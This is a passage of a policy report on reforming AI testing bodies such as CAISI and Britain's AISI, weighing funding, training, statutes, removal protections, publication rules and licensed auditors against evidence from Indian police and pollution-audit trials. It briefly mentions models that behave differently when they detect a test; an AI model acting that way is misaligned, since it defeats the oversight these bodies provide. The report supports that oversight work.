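Governments can also share the cost of building tests. The United States and nine other governments already exchange testing methods through an international network, and the *Just Security* article proposes that close allies regularly publish joint assessments. Sharing would make it cheaper to replace outdated tests, but bodies that used the same flawed task would all make the same mistake.

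Salvador and colleagues propose training for the officials who buy AI systems, not for testers. Fewer than 15,000 people registered for the existing programme in 2024, although the Pentagon alone has 186,000 procurement staff. Better training could help these officials act on a tester's warning, but it would not help anyone find dangers in the AI systems.

### The Rajasthan police trial

Nobody appears to have run a randomised trial of these reforms at an AI testing body. The closest evidence is a police experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan that tested training alongside a measure that partly addressed political interference. *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) reports on 162 police stations serving almost 8 million people.

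The political part of the experiment was a freeze on staff transfers at 125 randomly chosen police stations. Politicians often impose transfers on the Rajasthan police, allegedly for partisan or corrupt reasons, and officers who expect to move soon have little reason to get to know an area. Separately, the researchers varied the share of staff who were trained, from none to all.

Police training worked for only some skills. Before the training, fewer than 30 per cent of crime victims were satisfied with the police. Satisfaction was 15 to 19 percentage points higher at stations that trained all their staff than at stations that trained none. Training a quarter of the staff had almost no effect, while training half brought roughly the full benefit.

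Most of the improvement seems to have come from a three-day course on communication and dealing with the public, which 1,541 officers took. Another 292 places, on a six-day course in methods such as collecting evidence, went to investigators. Retired senior officers graded case files from before and after the training. Trained investigators scored 0.15 points higher for fieldwork on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so the six-day course may have made no difference and probably did not make a large one.

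The freeze was supposed to stop all administrative transfers for at least two years, except in documented cases of misconduct. But 21 per cent of staff at these stations still moved, compared with 32 per cent elsewhere. Politicians and people within the police pressed for particular transfers, and senior officers did not always resist.

Where the freeze on transfers was the only reform apart from training, victims' satisfaction was 14 to 28 points higher. The lower estimate could be due to chance, and most or all of the gain disappeared when the police combined the freeze with other reforms. But the freeze stopped only about a third of transfers, while 88 per cent of the officers selected for training attended, so the trial cannot show that protecting officers from political transfers helps less than training them.

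One of the most effective measures, which the police leaders had not suggested, was to have researchers pose as victims, try to report invented crimes, and then reveal who they were. Police stations had a reason to refuse such reports, because their superiors judged them partly by the number of recorded crimes. At first, comparison stations accepted 48 per cent of the reports. After five visits, the rate was close to 75 per cent, although the police knew that nobody would be punished for refusing.

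A government could test an AI testing body in a similar way by sending it a model with a known dangerous ability, disguised as an ordinary new release. This would show whether the staff found the danger and whether managers reported it. The disguise would have to be convincing, because the police suspected a decoy in about 18 per cent of visits.

The trial also showed that official records can overstate compliance. Two other reforms gave staff regular days off with rotating duties and put volunteer observers in stations. Both reduced the authority of the station chiefs who had to carry them out. Official records showed almost complete compliance, but surveyors who visited when observers were supposed to be present found one only about 10 per cent of the time. A testing body's own statement that it has carried out a reform is similarly weak evidence that anything has changed.

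### More inspections in Gujarat

A larger budget would let a testing body run more tests, but an experiment with pollution inspectors in Gujarat, India, shows that more checks may achieve little. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes the experiment, which researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. The regulator had too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the rules required. Between 2009 and 2011, the researchers provided the resources for about three inspections a year at 481 randomly chosen plants and compared them with 479 others.

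The extra inspections more than doubled the total at the first group of plants. The researchers assigned them at random within the group, so the regulator could not choose where they took place. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that these plants complied with the pollution limits only slightly more often than the others.

They think the extra inspections did little because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, the regulator knew little about which plants polluted most, and better monitoring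 would have reduced emissions further.

A testing body must similarly choose where to concentrate its tests. Suppose it can run 1,000 attempts at a difficult hacking task across 20 models, one of which succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts. If it makes 50 attempts with each model, it has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing that model succeed. If it first uses tests that need fewer resources to pick out the five models that seem most dangerous, and the dangerous one is among them, 200 attempts with each raise the chance to about 87 per cent.

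A law that required the same tests for every model could therefore waste much of a larger budget. But if testers are free to choose what to test, an official can steer them away from a favoured company's model. Requiring a fixed minimum of testing for every model, and letting testers decide how to spend the rest of the budget, would limit both problems.

The Indian results apply only partly to AI testers. A short course would probably add less for AI testers, who are already specialists, than for Rajasthan's constables, who need only ten years of schooling. The police and the pollution regulator also deal with hundreds of similar stations or factories, while a testing body handles a few models that change quickly. Neither trial tested higher pay or hiring outside experts, so the case for these reforms in AI testing depends on weaker evidence, such as the comparison between CAISI and AISI.

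### Hiring from the companies

Many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. They may be too lenient because they own shares in those companies, feel loyal to former colleagues or hope to return. A tester with a grudge against a former employer might be too harsh.

A government body without technical experts also risks capture. If it cannot run its own tests, it has to trust the developer's, much as Japan's nuclear regulator and the FAA relied on the companies they oversaw.

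Requiring experts hired from AI developers to sell their shares and recuse themselves from decisions about their former employers would reduce the conflict of interest, although having to sell shares discourages applicants. Recusal works better if the experts come from several companies. If a body's 15 experts come equally from five developers, three have to step aside from each test. That number rises to nine when the body tests models from a developer that used to employ nine of them.

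The part-time reserve has a harder problem because its members would still work for their companies. A reservist from OpenAI who tested an unreleased Anthropic model would learn a competitor's secrets, and Anthropic might refuse to provide the model. Reservists from AI companies could instead help build general testing software, and people from universities and security firms could test unreleased models.

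Funding can create similar conflicts. OpenAI has urged policymakers to increase CAISI's funding, according to ABC News, but this creates no conflict if Congress provides the money, since OpenAI cannot withdraw it after a bad report. A proposed NIST Foundation would need stricter rules because it would let companies and charities support the agency's work. Companies could reasonably pay for general training, but they should not choose who tests their own models.

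### What more capacity would leave untouched

More funding would probably reduce some of CAISI's weaknesses. CAISI tends to report lower scores on one software benchmark than other evaluators do, and more staff time might help it get better results from the models it tests. More funding could also let it restore the censorship tests that disappeared from its reports on Chinese models, if it dropped them for lack of staff.

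Other failures happened after the technical work was finished. More testers would not have shortened the reported delay to the DeepSeek R1 results or prevented the reported June 2026 instruction to stop publishing assessments.

Higher salaries would not have kept Collin Burns in his post if the White House removed him because he had worked for Anthropic. They might also fail to attract experts from other companies the White House disfavors, if those experts expected the same treatment. Even with more money, CAISI would still lack the power to make anyone act on its findings, which is one reason Transformer gives for why funding alone might not be enough.

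AISI already has about as much money as the Institute for Progress recommends for CAISI, but still could not test Mythos 5.1 before release.

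## Reforms that protect independence

Some reforms aim to protect a testing body from outside pressure rather than improve its tests, but officials or companies can still get around each one.

### The two American bills

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved 29–0 in June 2026, would give CAISI a basis in law. The committee lists seven amendments that members offered to the sponsor's final text, on subjects such as child safety, funding and standards for AI agents. None concerned the director's job security or the publication of findings.

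The draft Great American AI Act is more ambitious. Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the first bill, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The table compares the text of the first bill, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), with Obernolte and Trahan's (2026) draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

| Provision | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
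|---|---|---|
| Director | The commerce secretary appoints one, with no fixed term or protection from dismissal | The same |
| Location | Inside NIST | Inside the Commerce Department but outside NIST |
| Money | $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from large developers and private auditors |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary for CAISI, compulsory for licensed private auditors |
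| Publication | The director may publish assessments | The director publishes summaries of the auditors' combined findings |
| Expiry | After five years | After three years |

Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on 4 June and then split it into 11 bills, because up to eight committees would have had to consider it as a single bill. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported on 23 July that the part on private auditors had become the FRONTIER Act. By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, wrote that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

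Bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models, but thinks that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### A mandate in law

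A statute would stop a commerce secretary from rewriting CAISI's mission in a press statement, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025. Obernolte's main argument is continuity, and he told a hearing in January that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to set up a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reported that four senators from both parties introduced a bill in February that would also put the centre into law.

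Both House texts also address CAISI's lack of influence. They would give its director the right to take part in any formal White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These rights could help, because CAISI's staff seem to have missed the first White House discussions of Anthropic's Mythos. However, officials could still leave the director out by making decisions in informal meetings.

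Another clause in both texts could reduce CAISI's influence. It forbids any government body from using information a company has given CAISI to regulate that company's related activities. Jeffrey Kessler, the export-control official, told Congress that assessing the risks of Anthropic's models was CAISI's job. If CAISI's assessment drew on information from Anthropic, the clause might have prevented Kessler's bureau from relying on that assessment. The clause has a sensible purpose, since companies will share more if they know the government can't use the information against them. But it could stop officials from acting on the most serious findings.

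Politicians could also weaken a body with a statute by cutting its budget or leaving its top post empty.

Britain's AISI still has no statute. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said the government would legislate to make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough or the government was considering "additional statutory requirements" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

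### Fixed terms and the Supreme Court

A fixed term with protection from dismissal is the most direct defence against removals like that of Collin Burns. Officials could remove a director early only for a reason written in the law, such as neglect of duty. They could still appoint a loyalist, or leave the post vacant and rely on an acting director.

The Supreme Court made such protection much harder to provide in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026. It ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent and made similar protections at dozens of other agencies run by boards doubtful, according to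 the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". On the same day, it ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in her post while her case continued, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An AI testing body set up in 2023 would have difficulty claiming a similar tradition.

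CAISI's director may have a better argument. The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official such as a cabinet secretary. Older rulings let Congress protect some of them, particularly those with limited duties and no power to make policy. The Court also said that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a mandate from Congress against private parties. CAISI does not do this, because it writes no binding rules and cannot punish anyone.

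If courts accept that argument, the director would be harder to protect from dismissal as CAISI gained power. Under the Great American AI Act, the director would write regulations and could revoke an auditor's licence, which looks much more like executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between a protected director who can only report and a powerful one whom the president can dismiss.

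The Congressional Research Service describes several remaining options. Congress could require the Senate to confirm the director, which would make it harder to appoint an unqualified loyalist but might prolong vacancies. It could instead put a board in charge and require more than a simple majority for some decisions. On a board with three members from the president's party and two from the other, a rule requiring four votes would give the minority a veto.

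If such a rule required four votes to publish a warning, any two members could suppress it. Requiring four votes to withhold a warning instead would prevent the president's party from suppressing it alone. But after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss the two minority members. The remaining three could not suppress a warning until a loyalist filled an empty seat and gave them the fourth vote.

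A duty to explain a dismissal is weaker still. American law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before dismissing an inspector general, a watchdog inside a federal department. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving the notice. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

### Publication by default

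A rule of publication by default would require a testing body to release each finding by a deadline unless a named official signed a written exception. The exception would cover only specified secrets, such as the details of an unrepaired flaw, and would expire unless the official renewed it. The rule would bind whoever holds the director's post. Congress can probably still impose such a rule, because the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedures that Congress sets for agencies.

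Such a rule also works whether or not anyone knows why publication is delayed. A deadline would have forced someone to publish or sign an exception when Commerce leaders were reportedly indecisive about the DeepSeek R1 results, and again when White House officials reportedly halted publication in June 2026.

By May 2026, officials would have had to sign about 35 exceptions, one for each evaluation that CAISI had completed but not published. Many would have been justified, but an inspector could have checked whether the unjustified ones favoured particular companies.

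Officials could evade the deadline by never declaring a report finished. Congress could make this harder by counting the deadline from the start of testing and requiring a public list of all tests, including those with secret results. Officials might then stop staff from testing models that could produce awkward results, but the public would be able to see that those models were missing from the list.

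The AI Security and Innovation Act leaves publication to the director, who must follow NIST's internal review procedures where practicable. This gives the director a legal basis for publishing, but a nervous director could choose not to. The bill also bars CAISI from publishing information a company has provided unless the company agrees. Depending on how courts read "information", a company might be able to block a report on its unreleased model.

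### Guaranteed access

If a testing body had a legal right to test models, a developer could not punish it for criticism by withholding the next model. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give this right to the NSA rather than CAISI. Developers would have to provide their most capable models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model and could extend the review by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

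Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but they could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but officials could help a favoured company by letting the deadline pass. An agency with too few testers could also miss the deadline unintentionally.

A national law would not have solved AISI's problem in September, when it lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Britain could require tests before a company sells a model there, but the company could then release the model only in other countries.

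### Moving the body

Critics of housing CAISI in the Commerce Department point out that the department exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with reporting that an American product is dangerous. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar conflict before Fukushima. The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow but not require the commerce secretary to study whether CAISI should leave NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State.

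Moving CAISI to either the Energy Department or the War Department would create a conflict of interest. The Energy Department has national security expertise, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the War Department buys AI systems. CAISI could also lose the protection of NIST's scientific review procedures.

Moving CAISI to another department would block pressure from its current parent department, but most of the reported pressure on CAISI came from the White House. The president can dismiss the head of any department Congress might move it to.

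### Licensed private auditors

Private auditors do not work for the president, so officials cannot simply order them to change a finding. The Great American AI Act would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a licensed auditor twice a year. A developer would have to show the auditor its unredacted records and systems, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing. CAISI would license the auditors and could take their licences away.

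Under the draft, an auditor that found that a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who had signed up for such reports. The states could sue the developer themselves. This is one of the draft's better protections against political interference, because officials in several governments would have to cooperate to suppress the warning. However, Transformer notes that the draft does not force developers to follow their auditors' recommendations.

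The draft's main weakness is that each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, as under the voluntary accord of September 2026. Illinois was the first state to pass a law requiring annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Trahan's office says the draft would bring state safety laws like this one under federal control.

Audits can be badly inaccurate when firms hire their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the factories broke the limit on particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

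The researchers changed the auditors' incentives at 233 randomly chosen factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

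The incentives probably made the auditors' reports more accurate, since the same profession had been producing false reports with the same equipment. In the other Gujarat experiment, giving the same regulator more inspections achieved much less. But the researchers introduced most of the changes in the audit trial together, so it cannot show which one mattered most.

An AI law could copy the design by having CAISI assign auditors and pay them from developers' fees. Rechecks would need to be more frequent than in Gujarat because there are so few developers. If CAISI rechecked one audit in five, an auditor with one client and two audits a year would have only a 36 per cent chance of a recheck in the first year. With only a handful of companies to cover, CAISI could afford to recheck every audit. The rechecks would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, since competent testers can disagree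 more easily about an AI model than about the dust from a chimney.

The draft would also give auditors near-total immunity from lawsuits. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Immunity may persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but it removes one of the usual penalties for careless work and leaves CAISI's licensing as the main check on it. An administration that wanted lenient audits could pressure CAISI to license lenient auditors.

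### A body that the industry funds

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that supervises American brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join and pay its fees, and it can fine them. A similar body for AI would not rely on Congress for its budget, so politicians could not cut its funding, and it would not be bound by federal pay scales.

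It would still answer to the government indirectly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can review its penalties. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

Industry influence would be a greater danger in AI than in finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while only six companies signed the September accord. If six developers split the cost of an $84 million body equally, each would pay $14 million, and any one of them could put a sixth of the budget at risk by threatening to leave. Membership would therefore have to be compulsory, and people from outside the industry would need to control the board.

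Under the Great American AI Act, developers would pay fees into a separate Treasury account, and CAISI could spend the money without waiting for Congress. A developer could not withhold its fee after a bad report, but a director under political pressure could set the fees too low.

### Testing with other countries

If two countries test a model together, neither government can easily hide what the other already knows. The AI Security and Innovation Act would allow, but not require, CAISI to share information and exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, except in countries the United States treats as adversaries.

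The benefit of joint testing depends on who can publish the results. Suppose each government has a 30 per cent chance of wanting to suppress a particular finding, independently of the other. If either country may publish alone, the finding stays secret only when both want to suppress it, a 9 per cent chance. If both must consent, either can block publication, and the chance rises to 51 per cent. An agreement that requires both countries' consent would therefore make suppression more likely than if one country had tested the model alone.

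Even a good agreement would not prevent a government from asking its own companies to withhold models from the partner, as the White House reportedly did with AISI. Smaller partners might also soften their findings to avoid losing access.

### Whether independence improves the work

Evidence from bank supervision supports greater independence. *Does Regulatory and Supervisory Independence Affect Financial Stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020) scored the legal independence of bank regulators in 43 countries from 1999 to 2019 and combined the scores with data on individual banks. After reforms that increased independence, banks had a smaller share of loans that borrowers were failing to repay. The paper found no sign that banks became less efficient or profitable.

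The timing of reforms is not random, so other improvements made at the same time could explain part of the result. The scores also measure what the law says, which may differ from how politicians behave. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change, so independence may achieve less for a body that can only write reports.

Two studies of the Pendleton Act of 1883, which replaced political patronage with competitive exams for some federal jobs, reached different conclusions about protecting ordinary staff. Aneja and Xu (2024), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, followed American post offices as the reform reached them and found that it reduced delivery errors and raised productivity. The gains were largest in election years, when political pressure on jobs was probably strongest.

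Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, found less benefit in the customs service. The exams brought in employees with better professional backgrounds, and fewer staff left, but the cost of collecting each dollar of revenue did not improve. The customs districts also began hiring more people into posts exempt from the exams.

Those exempt posts may explain why a reform could work in one service and fall short in another. If Congress protected CAISI's testers but left the jobs above them open to patronage, an administration could add political managers to rewrite the testers' reports. A law would need to protect everyone who can change a finding.

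Staff also need to be able to complain safely. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, the former officials who told the Associated Press about CAISI's informal reporting to the White House asked for anonymity to avoid reprisals against current staff. Restoring the Commerce Department's ban on political interference would give current staff a rule to cite and would not require an act of Congress.

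### Escaping democratic control

Some people object that an independent body may ignore elected representatives. A complaint by the Commons Business and Trade Committee in September 2026 shows what this might look like. The committee had asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. AISI took almost two months to reply, then proposed a date when Parliament would be in recess.

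Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote to AISI's director, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." He asked for a reply within eight days and sent a copy to the minister.

The complaint is fair, but it is poor evidence against independence, because AISI is part of a government department and answers to a minister. Its slowness may also be innocent, since Britain's prime minister and AISI's director both changed around that time. A statute could help by requiring the director to appear before Parliament within a fixed period. Members of Congress may soon have less trouble getting answers from CAISI, because Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey has promised a great many subpoenas.

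Lawmakers can also keep control by making a body's mandate expire, as both American texts do. This forces Congress to review CAISI's work, but it also gives the centre a reason to avoid offending anyone as the date approaches. A scheduled review without automatic abolition would reduce this pressure.

A body that is independent of ministers may also drift towards industry. In September Onwurah complained about Matt Clifford, the chair of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), who had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his ARIA post. ARIA funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI, and Parliament gave it unusual freedom from ministers. Onwurah called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage through recusal.

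Nothing in Onwurah's letter shows that Clifford misused his position, but ARIA's legal independence did not prevent the conflict. A law that protects a testing body from politicians should therefore also bar its leaders from working for the companies it tests, during their term and for some time afterwards.

### Failures that independence would not cure

Independence would not help testers recognise a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. It also would not have exposed the industrial-grade silicone in PIP's breast implants. No politician was protecting the company, and the certifier missed the silicone because its visits were too predictable. Europe's AI certifiers would still be idle if they were fully independent of ministers, because many of the standards they need are unfinished.

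Publication by default could even make a weak body more harmful. The invented Body A from earlier flags 60 per cent of dangerous models and 40 per cent of safe ones. If one model in nine is dangerous, about 84 per cent of its warnings will be false. The rule would make all of them public, and companies would have good reason to ignore the next one. Along with its warnings, such a body should have to publish its error rates on models with known abilities, so that readers can judge how much to trust the warnings.
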